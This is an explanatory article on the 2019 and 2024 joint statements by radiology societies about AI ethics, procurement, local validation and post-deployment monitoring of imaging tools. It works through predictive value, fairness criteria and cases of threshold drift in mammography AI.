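# Joint statements by radiology societies on the ethics and use of AI, 2019 to 2026

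## Background and the 2019 statement on ethics

Radiologists are physicians who interpret medical images, such as X-rays and CT or MRI scans, and report what they find to the patient's doctors. Since 2019 their professional societies have published two joint statements on the use of artificial intelligence (AI) in that work. Seven European and North American societies wrote the 2019 statement, which sets out ethical principles. Five societies wrote the 2024 statement, which gives practical advice on developing, buying, implementing and monitoring AI tools. The American College of Radiology (ACR) took part in both.

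A multisociety statement of this kind advises the members of the societies that publish it but is not binding. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may market an AI tool as a medical device, hospitals decide whether to buy it, and courts decide malpractice claims. All of them may look to the professional societies for guidance on good practice, so a joint statement can influence these decisions, but only indirectly.

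### Imaging AI and its measures

A typical imaging AI tool analyzes the pixels of an examination and returns a narrow answer, such as "fracture" or "no fracture", an outline around a suspicious spot, or a measurement. Developers usually build it by supervised learning, which means they feed a program many labeled images and adjust it until it can predict the labels of images outside the training set. The finding they treat as correct when they score the output is called the ground truth.

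Sensitivity is the share of patients with a disease whom the tool flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the disease whom it does not flag. To judge how far to trust a given alarm, a radiologist needs the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of positive results that are correct, which depends on how common the disease is. Suppose a fracture tool with a sensitivity and a specificity of 90% is used on 1,000 patients. If 200 of them have a fracture, the tool finds 180 and raises 80 false alarms, for a PPV of about 69%. If only 10 have one, it finds 9 and raises 99 false alarms, for a PPV of about 8%.

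Accuracy can also fall after installation because of data drift, a change over time in the images or patients a tool receives. This can happen when a hospital replaces its scanner or a clinic starts to refer older patients. The 2019 statement uses the broader term "dataset shift", which covers any mismatch between the training images and the images in use, including one present from the first day of use.

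### How seven societies wrote it

The ACR had six partners on the 2019 statement. Three were general radiology societies, the Canadian Association of Radiologists (CAR), the European Society of Radiology (ESR) and the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA). Two specialize in imaging informatics, the European Society of Medical Imaging Informatics (EuSoMII) and its American counterpart, the Society for Imaging Informatics in Medicine (SIIM). The sixth was the American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM). Most of the eighteen authors were radiologists or imaging informatics specialists, and they worked with two patient advocates, the MIT philosopher Jack Spencer and two lawyers, one of them the ACR's general counsel.

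The societies released a draft of *Ethics of AI in Radiology* for public comment. Zagoudis (2019), in *New Consensus Document Explores Ethical Use of AI in Radiology*, reported on March 5 that the 38-page document was open for comment until April 15, but the draft itself gives the deadline as April 7. No society had endorsed the text at that stage. The draft admits that it had "not provided many practical recommendations" and says that the final version was expected to include more.

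The final statement adds sections on security and open source software that were not in the draft. The draft's introduction asked radiology to inspect AI for unintended consequences, and the final introduction also calls for "legitimately chosen regulatory boards" to vet tools before anyone uses them. The draft claimed that synthetic images, which are artificial scans that developers generate to enlarge a training set, pose no risk to patients' data. The final statement claims only that they minimize the risk, and it demands that vendors disclose their use of images from one common generating technique.

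The finished statement has a full version and a summary. The societies posted the full version, *Ethics of AI in Radiology* (Geis, Brady and colleagues, 2019), on their websites. The same authors condensed it into *Ethics of artificial intelligence in radiology* (2019), which four journals published jointly. SIIM announced the publication on October 1 in *Major NA and European Radiology Organizations Publish Statement on Ethics of AI* (2019). Both versions divide the subject into data, algorithms and practice, following a scheme from the philosopher Luciano Floridi.

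### Data

Ownership of a scan depends on where it is taken. In the United States, Geis and colleagues explain, the facility that performs the imaging owns the data and the patient has a right to a copy. Federal rules do not require consent for retrospective research on de-identified records. Canada's rules are similar. In the European Union, they write, patients own their identifiable data under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and must consent explicitly to any reuse. That overstates the law somewhat. The GDPR gives people rights over their data but does not define them as owners, and consent is one of several legal grounds for processing.

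The 2019 statement requires informed consent and holds that patients have consented to others' use of their data only if they first learn what the data are worth in money. It does not explain how a hospital would calculate that value. A single scan may be worth almost nothing alone but a good deal as one of a million, and its price depends on labels that someone else adds later. This requirement also fits poorly with the American practice of research without consent, which the statement describes without objecting to it.

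Their worry about money comes from cases like the Royal Free's. In 2015 this British National Health Service trust gave DeepMind Health access to 1.6 million identifiable records at no charge. Geis and colleagues also describe companies that approach surgeons or lung specialists for images, so that the radiology department discovers the contract only afterwards. Based on such cases, they call agreements that give one party exclusive use of data unethical, which is one of the few flat prohibitions in the statement. They argue that these agreements take useful data out of general circulation and concentrate power. They also call self-governance by the owners of data "unwise" and want regulators to have real authority over those owners.

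A scan can identify a patient even after the name is removed. Software can rebuild a face from a CT of the head and match it to a photograph. X-rays show necklaces and pacemaker serial numbers, and ultrasound machines often write patient details into the image. Some American centers have two people check each item by eye before releasing it publicly. Even so, according to the 2019 statement, an organization skilled at handling very large datasets could probably re-identify "just about any radiology exam". The statement calls for practitioners to be open with patients about this.

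The labels in training data can also be wrong. The 2019 statement gives the example of the scaphoid, a small wrist bone whose fractures often do not show on the first X-ray. A radiologist reads the image as normal, the pain persists, and a second X-ray two weeks later shows the break. If developers take the first report as ground truth, they train the tool to repeat the miss. If they use the later image, they need records that many datasets lack. Agreement among three radiologists would give better labels, but the statement considers it prohibitively expensive in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* (Brady and Neri, 2020) adds an example from the pandemic. A hazy pattern on chest CT has many causes, and if developers labeled that pattern "COVID-19" in early 2020, their tool would go on finding COVID-19 in patients with other conditions.

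Bias, which the statement defines as systematic deviation from the truth, enters mainly through the choice of cases. Images from one hospital represent that hospital's patients. Collections tend to over-represent disease because normal examinations, though most common in practice, are less interesting to collect. Equipment also matters. A radiologist adjusts easily to a weaker MRI magnet or a thicker CT slice, but a model trained only on 3-tesla MRI may not give the same results at 1.5 tesla.

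### Algorithms

The 2019 statement gives fairly specific advice on evaluation. Developers should refine a model on one set of images and report its performance on another set that was not used to develop it. They should count true and false results separately for women, men and other groups, since a good average can hide poor results for some of them. They should also expect regulatory clearance to resolve fewer questions than buyers hope. In one scenario, a hospital buys an FDA-cleared lung cancer model with high published accuracy, gets much lower accuracy on its own patients, and wants to retrain it. The statement leaves open whether the vendor may refuse and who is liable for the altered version.

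The statement's treatment of fairness is weak because it recommends two criteria that can conflict and gives no guidance on choosing between them. Geis and colleagues ask for predictive parity, which usually means an equal PPV across groups, and also for equalized odds, which means equal rates of false positives and false negatives. They concede that the balance may be difficult in practice. Where a disease is more common in one group than another, it is mathematically impossible for an imperfect tool to meet both criteria, so someone has to choose which matters more for the task. The conflict arises because PPV depends on how common the disease is. In the fracture example above, PPV fell from 69% to 8% because fractures became rarer, while sensitivity and specificity stayed fixed.

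The summary treats transparency as a condition of trust, because investigators need to know why an algorithm produced its result if it contributes to an injury. But openness about a model's workings can also help an attacker, give away a company's intellectual property, or expose personal data hidden in the training set. The body of the summary therefore asks for AI that is "appropriately transparent", which fits this argument better than the abstract's stronger phrase, "maximum transparency". Ridley's *Societies team up to promote ethics in radiology AI*, published on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, repeated the abstract's wording.

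The 2019 statement defines explainability as the ability to say, in terms a person understands, what happened when a model made a decision. According to its summary, deep learning models had "well over 100 million parameters" (the adjustable numbers inside the network) and were "virtually incomprehensible", and more explainable models usually performed worse. These remarks reflect the models of 2019, and 100 million parameters is now a small number. Foundation models, which developers train on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, often have billions. The American College of Radiology reports that its vice chair, Christoph Wald, called 2026 the "year of the foundation model" at a European congress. Jha, Durak and colleagues (2025) have proposed separate ethical guidance for these models in *Ethical framework for responsible foundational models in medical imaging*.

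The 2019 statement's account of clinical experience is also out of date. It said that nobody had substantial experience of using AI for rigorous patient care in diverse settings. AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* reports that radiology now accounts for 1,059 of the 1,357 AI devices with FDA clearance. The statement's doubt about what clearance proves has held up better, since only three of the 1,357 devices have been tested on outcomes such as death or readmission.

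The societies' fallback on explainability has also lasted. If nobody can trace a fault through the network, they suggest, developers can still measure how consistent the results are and build in a mechanism that stops the tool and alerts a human when its outputs change or its certainty drops below a set level. They moved toward this position between the long text and the summary. In the long text, they ask whether those responsible can explain how their AI makes predictions. In the summary, they add the alternative "or at least reliably predict the results" on known datasets, which is a much easier test and probably the one a hospital can apply.

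According to the 2019 statement, radiology as a field had no defense against adversarial attacks, in which someone alters an image, often invisibly, so that a model misreads it.

### Practice

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The 2019 statement distinguishes two kinds of error that result. In an error of omission, the human fails to notice the tool's failure, as when the tool does not mark a tumor and a radiologist reading quickly misses it too. In an error of commission, the human accepts a wrong output despite evidence against it, for instance by reporting a normal blood vessel as a nodule because the tool outlined it. Omissions are more likely when radiologists read quickly or when the AI relies on features too subtle for people to see.

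Geis and colleagues draw their evidence from older software, the computer-aided detection programs that radiologists used to read mammograms. A few studies suggested that the original software made interpretation less accurate overall and reduced some radiologists' sensitivity. Geis and colleagues present over-reliance as a theory about the cause. Experiments on radiologists have since tested the effect more directly.

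The authors acknowledge that liability was unsettled. They expect that a radiologist who uses AI as an aid would remain liable, and that the manufacturer would probably be sued too. If software cleans up a low-dose CT scan and erases a subtle but important feature, they think responsibility "should surely reside more with the software developer". A radiologist might also face a claim for overriding a correct output or for not using an available tool. They want developers to be held to the same "do no harm" standard as physicians.

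Poorer hospitals may lack the staff, data and computing power to run AI systems. Automation bias does more damage where there is no local radiologist to veto a result. A tuberculosis tool from a rich country may also fail where HIV is common, because HIV changes the inflammation that tuberculosis causes and therefore how the disease looks on an image. The authors suggest public or private funding to make proven models affordable, but do not name a body to provide it.

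### Who answers, and who profits

One of the main commitments in the 2019 statement is that responsibility and accountability stay with "human designers or operators", and that radiologists remain ultimately responsible for patient care. This does not settle whether the designer or the operator answers for a given mistake, or guarantee that a human looks at each result. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers had said that autonomous systems should always be subordinate to human judgment, but Geis and colleagues object that this overlooks the possible benefits of autonomous tools. A radiologist with automation bias, the tendency to agree with the machine, can be fully accountable and still be a poor safeguard against its errors.

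The 2019 statement keeps radiologists in charge, which also protects their jobs. It acknowledges this conflict of interest, saying that it would be "perverse" to ignore radiologists' vested interest in not becoming redundant and that the public may need protection from that interest.

The other commitment is that future codes should promote any use of AI that helps patients and the common good, and should block the use of radiology data and algorithms for financial gain where those two benefits are missing. The authors accept that this "means leaving money on the table". The statement allows profit as such, but almost any company can describe its product as good for patients, and the statement includes no test of whether that description is sound.

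David Larson and colleagues at Stanford University took a firmer position in a framework that the journal *Radiology* published in March 2020. The two projects have overlapping origins, since early ideas for the framework came up at an April 2019 summit that the ACR and the RSNA co-sponsored, according to Borfitz (2020) in *Clinical Data Sharing for AI*. Larson's group argues that once doctors have used a scan to treat the patient, its purpose is fulfilled, and from then on nobody owns the data in the ordinary sense. The data instead become a public good for the benefit of future patients. RSNA's *Researchers Unveil Framework for Sharing Clinical Data in AI Era* explains that, under the framework, a company may profit from an algorithm it builds, but a hospital may not sell the data for profit. Larson told Borfitz that charging a reasonable access fee is acceptable but that exclusive deals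 are never acceptable.

The two texts agree on exclusive deals, but Larson's group is stricter on sales. It holds that a hospital does wrong by selling scans at a profit even if the resulting product saves lives, whereas the 2019 rule might allow that sale. The two texts disagree completely on consent. Ridley's *New framework could support ethical data sharing for AI* lists the conditions under which Larson's group would not require additional consent: the provider safeguards privacy, researchers use data in aggregate, an institution oversees the use, and patients can find out how their data may serve research. Patients would not necessarily be able to opt out. The ESR's earlier white paper, *What the radiologist should know about artificial intelligence*, took nearly the opposite view, that each patient should consent to use by a third party, and perhaps again when developers train an updated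 version.

Today's patients benefit from what medicine learned from earlier ones, so it seems fair, as Larson argues, that they contribute in turn. Megan Doerr of the open-science organization Sage Bionetworks, who welcomed the framework, told Borfitz that opt-outs would also make already biased data worse. But the framework depends on de-identification, which can never be fully achieved if the 2019 statement is right about how easily a capable company can re-identify a scan. Doerr made the same point, saying "We can't promise anybody that their privacy is going to be protected". Larson's group would forbid recipients to re-identify anyone and would release data only to users who identify themselves, and Larson wants regulations with penalties for misuse. Doerr asked who would enforce the rules and who would pay to host and standardize the data. In an editorial that Ridley quotes, Elizabeth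 Krupinski of Emory University expected most parties to accept the framework and thought the difficulty would be the minority who "simply ignore the ethical considerations".

### Questions without thresholds

Each of the 2019 statement's three parts ends with a list of questions that those responsible for an AI tool should be able to answer, with nineteen entries in all. They include "How and by whom are labels generated?", "How do we protect against malicious attacks on AI tools and data?" and a question about "what level of human oversight is necessary" for a given use. The questions are sensible, but a hospital could answer all of them badly without breaching the statement, which sets no minimum accuracy, no schedule for monitoring and no point at which to switch a tool off. The statement says that agencies will need authority to enforce the rules but doesn't name one.

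The 2019 statement is meant to be "aspirational rather than prescriptive" and a baseline for the groups that will draft regulations. It recommends that a committee of all those affected produce a proper ethical framework "in the very near future". In the European Society of Radiology's *Developing a code of ethics on AI in radiology*, Geis hoped that the statement "starts a rich discussion".

That defense is good for accuracy thresholds. The sensitivity needed to detect a collapsed lung has little to do with the accuracy needed to measure bone age, so a single figure would have been wrong for at least one of them. The defense is less convincing for procedure. Without knowing anything about a tool, the seven societies could have told every site to test it on its own patients before use, or to name the person who can turn it off. They showed they could write such rules when they condemned exclusive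 data contracts. They could not have appointed a regulator to enforce the rules, but they could have said what they would ask of their own members, and they left that for later codes.

The ACR, CAR, ESR and RSNA addressed the subject again in 2024, joined by the Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR). *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* restates the 2019 principles on well-being, harm and just distribution in nearly the same words, and adds practical advice, which the 2019 statement had mostly left out.

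## The 2024 statement: developing, approving and buying AI tools

Eleven authors, led by Adrian Brady of University College Cork, wrote the 2024 statement. Brady had also co-written the 2019 statement. Five journals published the same text, starting on January 22, 2024. One of them, *Radiology: Artificial Intelligence*, ran *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* with an editor's note that the RSNA's board had endorsed the article and that the journal had neither reviewed nor edited it.

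RANZCR was a new signatory, while the physicists' association (AAPM) and the two informatics societies (EuSoMII and SIIM) did not sign this time. Unlike the 2019 group, the 2024 authors all work in radiology or medical AI. That suits a text about purchasing, but patients might also have had views on which errors a hospital should tolerate.

Although its ethics section largely restates the 2019 principles, the 2024 statement is less strict about consent and financial gain. It lists informed consent as a requirement but then says "opt-out" or "presumed" consent may be enough, depending on the balance between the benefit to society and the patient's freedom to choose. This is closer to the position of Larson's group than to the 2019 statement. It quotes the 2019 rule against financial gain that does not help patients, but its conclusion says only that commercial interests "should not take primacy".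 It also says patients should know when AI is in use.

### Evidence from developers

Developers of radiology AI often start with the technology and datasets they already have and end up with a product nobody needs. The 2024 statement tells them to start from an unmet clinical need. It recommends the ACR's Define-AI directory, a catalog of possible uses, and advises developers whose idea is not in such a catalog to involve clinicians before spending much money.

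Developers then have to show that the tool improves on existing practice. The authors think this is easier where an open competition exists, such as those at the RSNA's annual meeting, because the organizers set the measures and publish a ranking. But a ranking only compares the entrants with one another on one set of images, and the winner may still do worse than an ordinary radiology department. Where there is no competition, the authors want developers to measure current clinical performance and compare the tool with approved software or with several radiologists who read the same cases.

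Such reader studies are expensive, and their results depend on how the radiologists use the tool. They may see its output before they look at the images, while they look, or only after they have formed an opinion. They may also use it just to decide which scan to read first. A hospital can't assume that a study's results apply if its own radiologists will use the tool differently.

According to the 2024 statement, a model may need stronger evidence if nobody can explain how it reaches its results. The authors suggest test data from outside institutions and a prospective trial in a setting like the one where hospitals will use it. This builds on the 2019 summary, which accepted reliable prediction as an alternative to explanation. It is less clear why explainable models should need less evidence, since they can also fail on an unfamiliar scanner, and only a test on that scanner's images would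 reveal the failure.

### Questions for regulators

The 2024 statement recommends that regulators request information about the company, the clinical use, implementation, product development, demonstration, cost and publications. Cost is an odd inclusion, since the FDA does not consider price when it clears a device.

The more useful advice is about how developers report performance. In weak submissions, they give a single accuracy figure with no range and present their system's best diagnoses without describing when it fails. A range matters because test sets are often small. If a tool finds 45 of 50 fractures, its measured sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 96%. If it finds 450 of 500, the interval narrows to about 87% to 92%. Neither interval accounts for differences between hospitals, which developers can measure only by testing at several.

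The 2024 statement recommends reporting failures in model cards, which list a model's limitations, errors and biases, often separately from its main results. It also recommends that developers submit a plan for monitoring their tools after sale and provide more evidence for more autonomous tools.

The statement mistakenly lists the European Medicines Agency (EMA) with the FDA among the agencies whose approval certifies that a device complies with the rules. The EMA regulates medicines and deals with devices only in special cases, such as products that contain a drug. Under the EU's Medical Device Regulation, the maker of a diagnostic AI tool normally applies to a notified body, an organization (often a private company) that a national authority has designated to assess devices. The notified body examines the maker's quality system and technical file and issues a certificate, and the maker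 then puts the CE mark on the product. Makers of the lowest-risk devices can declare conformity themselves.

The mistake does not affect the authors' argument that certification does not guarantee success in a clinic, but it could lead a buyer to ask the wrong organisation for the technical file. The four-digit number beside a CE mark identifies the notified body, while the manufacturer keeps the technical file. A CE mark also does not prove much about benefit. *Current practical experience with artificial intelligence in clinical radiology* (Becker, Kotter and colleagues, 2022) cites a review of 100 CE-marked products that found evidence of efficacy beyond diagnostic accuracy for only 18.

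### Cost and return

The license fee is usually a small part of what a hospital pays for an AI tool. The 2024 statement also lists the costs of legal work, IT integration, training, computing infrastructure, maintenance and monitoring. Buyers should also ask whether the vendor will stay in business, since vendors are merging and few insurers pay for AI.

Buying can also take much longer than planned. *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* follows a program to bring chest AI to 66 National Health Service trusts in England. The organizers expected to agree contracts by November 2023 and start clinical use in December. In the networks that the evaluators studied closely, contracts were signed between March and September 2024. By June 2025 the tools were in use at 43 of the 66 trusts.

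For hospitals and imaging centers that charge for each service, the 2024 statement lists the financial returns from AI as shorter hospital stays, faster emergency departments, quicker scans and a larger "volume of findings that require follow-up and/or treatment". According to the statement, less fatigue, easier recruitment and lower malpractice liability do not generally cover the cost. The extra findings should make a buyer uneasy, because a hospital that charges per scan earns money from follow-up even when the finding would never have harmed the patient. The 2019 statement opposed that kind of gain. A fairer calculation would count extra findings only where treating them helps.

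The market-research firm Black Book polled 212 finance, imaging and IT leaders in November 2025 and reported that three in four had no clear return on investment from imaging AI. AI also seems to save little labor. In the Royal College of Radiologists' *Clinical Radiology Census 2025*, which covers every UK radiology department, 13% of the departments that use AI to help interpret images said it had reduced their workload and 15% said it had increased it. Most of the rest saw no change.

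### Integration into the workflow

Software has to pick the right images from each examination and send them to the right AI tool. It often relies on labels that scanners attach to the files, but these vary from site to site and may be incomplete. The 2024 statement therefore suggests using a separate AI tool to identify the body part and whether the patient received contrast dye. This is probably more reliable than the labels, but the hospital then has to test a second tool.

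Most hospitals send an AI tool's results only to the PACS, the system doctors use to store and view images. Radiologists usually can't correct the results there, and the doctors who ordered the scan may see them without knowing how accurate the tool is. The authors want radiologists to be able to edit the results and vendors to receive the corrections.

### Which errors matter

A tool's error rate alone is a poor guide to its risk. The 2024 statement asks buyers to consider how often errors occur, how likely people are to notice them, how likely they are to correct the ones they notice, and what happens to the patient otherwise. It gives no formula, but the first three factors combine easily:

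Errors that reach patients = errors × (1 − probability of detection × probability of correction once detected)

Suppose a bone-age tool makes 50 errors in 1,000 examinations, and radiologists notice and correct 90% of them, so five errors reach patients. A brain-hemorrhage tool makes only 10 errors, but radiologists notice and correct only half, so five also reach patients. The hemorrhage tool is far more dangerous even though it makes fewer errors, because an overlooked hemorrhage can kill.

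This is one of the best ideas in the statement, but it is hard to apply before purchase. A hospital can estimate how often the tool makes errors by running it on old scans. That test won't show how many of the errors a tired radiologist will notice at night, or whether radiologists will lose the skill to do the task themselves after years of leaving it to software. *Does It Work, Help, and Stay?* (2025), a framework in the ACR's journal, puts a limited trial between offline testing and full deployment, which could supply some of the missing numbers.

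### The five-step evaluation

The 2024 statement recommends local testing more firmly in some passages than in others. In the passage on risk, each site would "ideally" test a tool on its own data, and a site that cannot should at least compare its scanners and patients with those in the vendor's test. In the passage on integration, buyers "should consider" local validation and should repeat it when the software or equipment changes. In the passage on clinical evaluation, local testing is "essential". Treating it as essential is the safest position, because comparing scanners and patients can only catch differences that someone thought to look for.

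The 2024 statement sets out the evaluation in five steps, which a hospital can carry out on past examinations without connecting the tool to its workflow:

1. Measure the tool's accuracy on local data, especially the PPV and the negative predictive value (the share of negative results that are correct).
2. Calculate the Enhanced Detection Rate, which estimates how many findings the tool would add to those of the radiologists.
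3. Collect "WOW" cases, in which the tool's result could affect a patient's care or the running of the hospital.
4. Sort the false positives, and if possible the false negatives, into types, so that radiologists know what to expect.
5. Decide whether the tool is worth deploying.

Like the 2019 statement, the 2024 statement sets no passing score for the evaluation. It also sets no minimum number of cases, though it could have explained how to choose a sample size.

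#### Predictive value and the pneumothorax example

The 2024 statement favors predictive values over sensitivity and specificity because radiologists see a tool's alarms and lose patience if most are false. It gives the example of pneumothorax, air between the lung and the chest wall that can collapse the lung. Pneumothorax is more common among inpatients, so the statement suggests running a pneumothorax tool only on inpatients' chest X-rays.

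The numbers below are illustrative. They assume a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95% in both groups.

| | Inpatients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Patients with pneumothorax | 100 (10%) | 100 (1%) |
| True alarms | 90 | 90 |
| False alarms | 45 | 495 |
| PPV | 67% | 15% |

By limiting the tool to inpatients, the hospital avoids 495 false alarms but loses 90 true ones. The radiologist would have found most of those 90 collapsed lungs without the tool, but alerts for the few others may be valuable because nobody was expecting a collapsed lung in an outpatient. Doctors often already know about an inpatient's collapsed lung and are treating it. The advice therefore reduces false alarms, but it may also restrict the tool to patients who need it less.

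PPV is also easy to measure wrongly. If a hospital assembles a test set in which half the images show a pneumothorax, the same tool will have a PPV of about 95%, far higher than radiologists will see in practice. The hospital should test on consecutive examinations, or measure sensitivity and specificity and then calculate the PPV from its own prevalence. *ESR Essentials*, a later set of recommendations from EuSoMII, recommends both kinds of measure and an estimate of local prevalence, which is better advice than preferring one kind. Negative predictive value needs similar care, because at 1% prevalence a program that never flagged an image would score 99%.

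#### The Enhanced Detection Rate

The table in the 2024 statement defines the Enhanced Detection Rate (EDR) as follows:

EDR = AI-positive examinations whose radiology report does not mention the finding ÷ radiology reports that contain the finding

Taken literally, the formula counts false alarms as improvements. Suppose the radiologists report 90 of the 100 pneumothoraces among the other patients and make no false reports. The tool catches 9 of the 10 they missed, if its misses are unrelated to theirs. It also raises 495 false alarms, so the EDR is (9 + 495) ÷ 90, or 560%. If the hospital counts only the 9 confirmed findings, the EDR is 10%.

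The literal formula can also make the tool look more useful where its alarms are less reliable. Under the same assumptions, the inpatients' EDR is 54 ÷ 90, or 60%, so the tool seems to add nine times as much for them as for the other group, although the confirmed rate is 10% in both. The authors surely meant confirmed findings, because their text refers to combining the radiologist's detections with the AI's "true positive results". The table omits that condition, and a busy department is more likely to copy the table than the text.

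In this example, confirmation requires someone to review 504 X-rays to find 9 missed pneumothoraces, preferably without seeing the tool's mark. Even the confirmed rate is a best case, because it assumes radiologists would accept every correct alarm they had first disagreed with. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* gives reason to doubt this assumption. Of 65 radiologists who answered questions about a brain-hemorrhage tool, only 2 trusted its output when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 12 found the frequency of false alarms acceptable.

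#### "WOW" cases

According to the 2024 statement, the final decision depends on the balance between the PPV and the number and value of the "WOW" cases. This is somewhat reasonable, because a tiny, harmless pneumothorax counts the same as a life-threatening one in accuracy figures, and radiologists tolerate more false alarms from a tool that has once kept them from missing something serious.

As evidence for a purchase, though, the cases invite selection bias. The evaluators choose them after seeing the results, with no fixed definition of what counts as impressive. A larger test will produce more of them even if the tool is no better. The five steps also have no opposite category for cases in which a false alarm would have led to a needless scan or procedure. In their advice to regulators, the same authors criticize developers for "selectively highlighting the best diagnoses made by their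 systems", which is much like what a buyer does by collecting "WOW" cases.

A hospital could fix most of this cheaply. Before the test, it could write down what counts as an important benefit and an important harm. Reviewers who do not know which vendor made the tool could then count these benefits and harms per 1,000 examinations. The best cases would still be useful for training radiologists.

### How hospitals test tools

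The 2024 statement relies on a survey by Becker and colleagues for evidence that users rarely check their tools. The ESR invited 27,700 radiologists in January 2022, and 690 (2.5%) replied. Of these, 276 had used AI in clinical practice, including 185 who had used it for diagnosis. Of those 185, 34% regularly checked the tool's accuracy against the radiologist's diagnosis, and 30% against the final diagnosis in the medical record. Yet 76% considered the findings reliable. Only 17% told patients about the AI.

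The 2024 statement describes this as a "large majority" who did not regularly assess accuracy. In the survey, 58% did not check against the radiologist and 62% did not check against the record. Some people skipped these questions, so the full share who did not check is unknown. Still, the true figures may well have been worse. Becker and colleagues think that people with a special interest in AI were more likely to reply, and half of the experienced users worked at academic institutions, where some of the checking may have been part of research.

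The ESR asked about routine supervision, whereas Pew Charitable Trusts' *Research Reveals Gaps in Oversight of Artificial Intelligence for Radiology* (2025) asked American hospitals what they did before using a tool widely. The answers come from 2022. Of 491 respondents, 44% used AI imaging tools. Among those using FDA-cleared products, 26% had tested all their tools on images from their own patients, 18% had tested some, 21% had tested none and 24% were not sure. Only 34% had received information about the training and validation data for every tool. The response rate was 15.8%, much higher than the ESR's but still low.

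Use has grown since then. The Royal College of Radiologists' *AI underused where it could deliver significant productivity gains, says RCR* reports that 75% of UK departments used AI in 2025, up from 69% in 2024. In the United States, *Current State of Artificial Intelligence Adoption and Implementation in Neuroradiology Departments* (Wintermark, Allen and colleagues, 2026) found that 81% of the neuroradiology departments surveyed used AI, mainly for stroke. The departments named cost, integration and limited evidence of efficacy as the main barriers. AuntMinnie's *AI tools may not meet breast radiologists' expectations in practice* reports that about 47% of 215 breast radiologists had put cancer-detection AI into use.

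Recent evidence on testing is more limited. Black Book's *4 in 5 RSNA Radiologists Say Their Organizations Quietly Use "Shadow AI"* describes a 2025 poll of 208 radiologists, four in five of whom said their organizations used AI outside formal governance. The firm urged hospitals to extend validation and monitoring "beyond a few flagship tools". The source is a press release from a company that sells market research, so its figures deserve less weight than Pew's, but they suggest that some tools now enter hospitals without any purchasing review.

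Radiologists seem to want AI tools tested on local data. In *Radiologists' Perspectives on AI Integration in Mammographic Breast Cancer Screening*, they rated their confidence in software tested this way at 9.3 out of 10, compared with 5.8 for vendors' own analyses. The American College of Radiology has since included local acceptance testing in its 2026 practice parameter.

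## The 2024 statement: monitoring and autonomous use

Testing an AI tool before purchase shows how it performs on one hospital's patients at one time. *Developing, purchasing, implementing and monitoring AI tools in radiology* says users should expect accuracy to fall afterwards, even though every approved tool at the time was "locked", meaning its parameters stayed fixed.

### Why a locked model loses accuracy

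A locked model always gives the same output for the same image, but the images it receives change. A new scanner or a software upgrade can alter noise or contrast enough to affect the model, even if a radiologist barely notices. The patient population changes too, and the model's positive predictive value falls if a disease becomes rarer. Doctors may also revise the criteria for a diagnosis, so an output that used to count as correct no longer does.

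Many tools produce a score and flag a case when the score passes a fixed threshold, so a small shift in scores can change the result for many patients. Researchers in Aberdeen documented this in 2023 by running Mia, a commercial breast-screening tool, on stored mammograms from 55,916 women whom NHS Grampian had screened between 2016 and 2019. At the vendor's preset threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled.

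The vendor then supplied a threshold for that site, but Mia's recall rate still jumped on four mammography machines at different dates, each coinciding with an upgrade of the machine's own software. The monthly rate rose from 8–13% before the upgrades to 24–39% after them, while the first human reader's rate hardly changed. With separate thresholds for the old and new software, Mia's recall rate fell to 13.0%, still more than twice the first reader's. Mia would then have flagged 91.4% of the cancers found at screening, compared with 86.1% for the first reader.

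The 2024 statement cites this study but attributes the jump to "an update of the AI tool". The tool, Mia, did not change during the study, and the University of Aberdeen refers to updates to "the mammography machine software". The same passage of the statement advises retesting after equipment changes, but a reader who remembers only the example might retest only when the AI vendor announces a new version.

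Google's mammography AI had a similar problem in London. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) ran it at 12 sites in 2023 without letting it affect anyone's care. They had chosen its recall threshold using images from 2016. The AI recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. After about two weeks the team made the threshold stricter, and the AI's rates fell to 6.7% and 10%. It still ranked cancers above normal mammograms as well as before, so the threshold was mostly at fault.

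Adjusting the AI's threshold for a particular machine isn't always enough. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) tested one commercial tool on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three makes of machine. With a single threshold, the tool flagged 23.5% of the Siemens examinations but only 5.0% of the Philips ones, and it missed 12 of the 33 cancers that radiologists had found on the Philips machine. With a threshold set for that machine, it still missed 8. Thirty-three cancers is a small sample, but the authors reasonably suggest that the AI may not be usable with some machines.

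### Periodic re-evaluation

The simplest way to monitor an AI tool is to repeat the acceptance test. A hospital collects recent local cases, similar in number and type to those in the first test, establishes the ground truth and measures accuracy again. The 2024 statement suggests this method for tools that staff cannot easily check day by day, such as those that take measurements, and for tools whose failure would not put patients in immediate danger.

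Besides running scheduled tests, a site should test each new version of the tool, because an improvement elsewhere may not carry over to the local site. Even a successful update can have uneven effects. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening* describes an update that gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening but made no difference for interval cancers, which appear between screening rounds.

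One weakness is delay. If a technician upgrades a scanner the day after the test, the hospital may not notice the effect for a year. The tests also need a large sample. Suppose a breast-screening tool's sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 80%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the fall at the usual level of statistical significance, a hospital needs about 200 cancers in each of the two tests. At 8 cancers per 1,000 women, each test requires screening about 25,000 women.

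In its advice to regulators, the statement mentions a cheaper method: keeping a fixed set of difficult cases and running the tool on it regularly. This would reveal a change in the tool but not in the scanners, because a locked model will always give the same answers to the same images.

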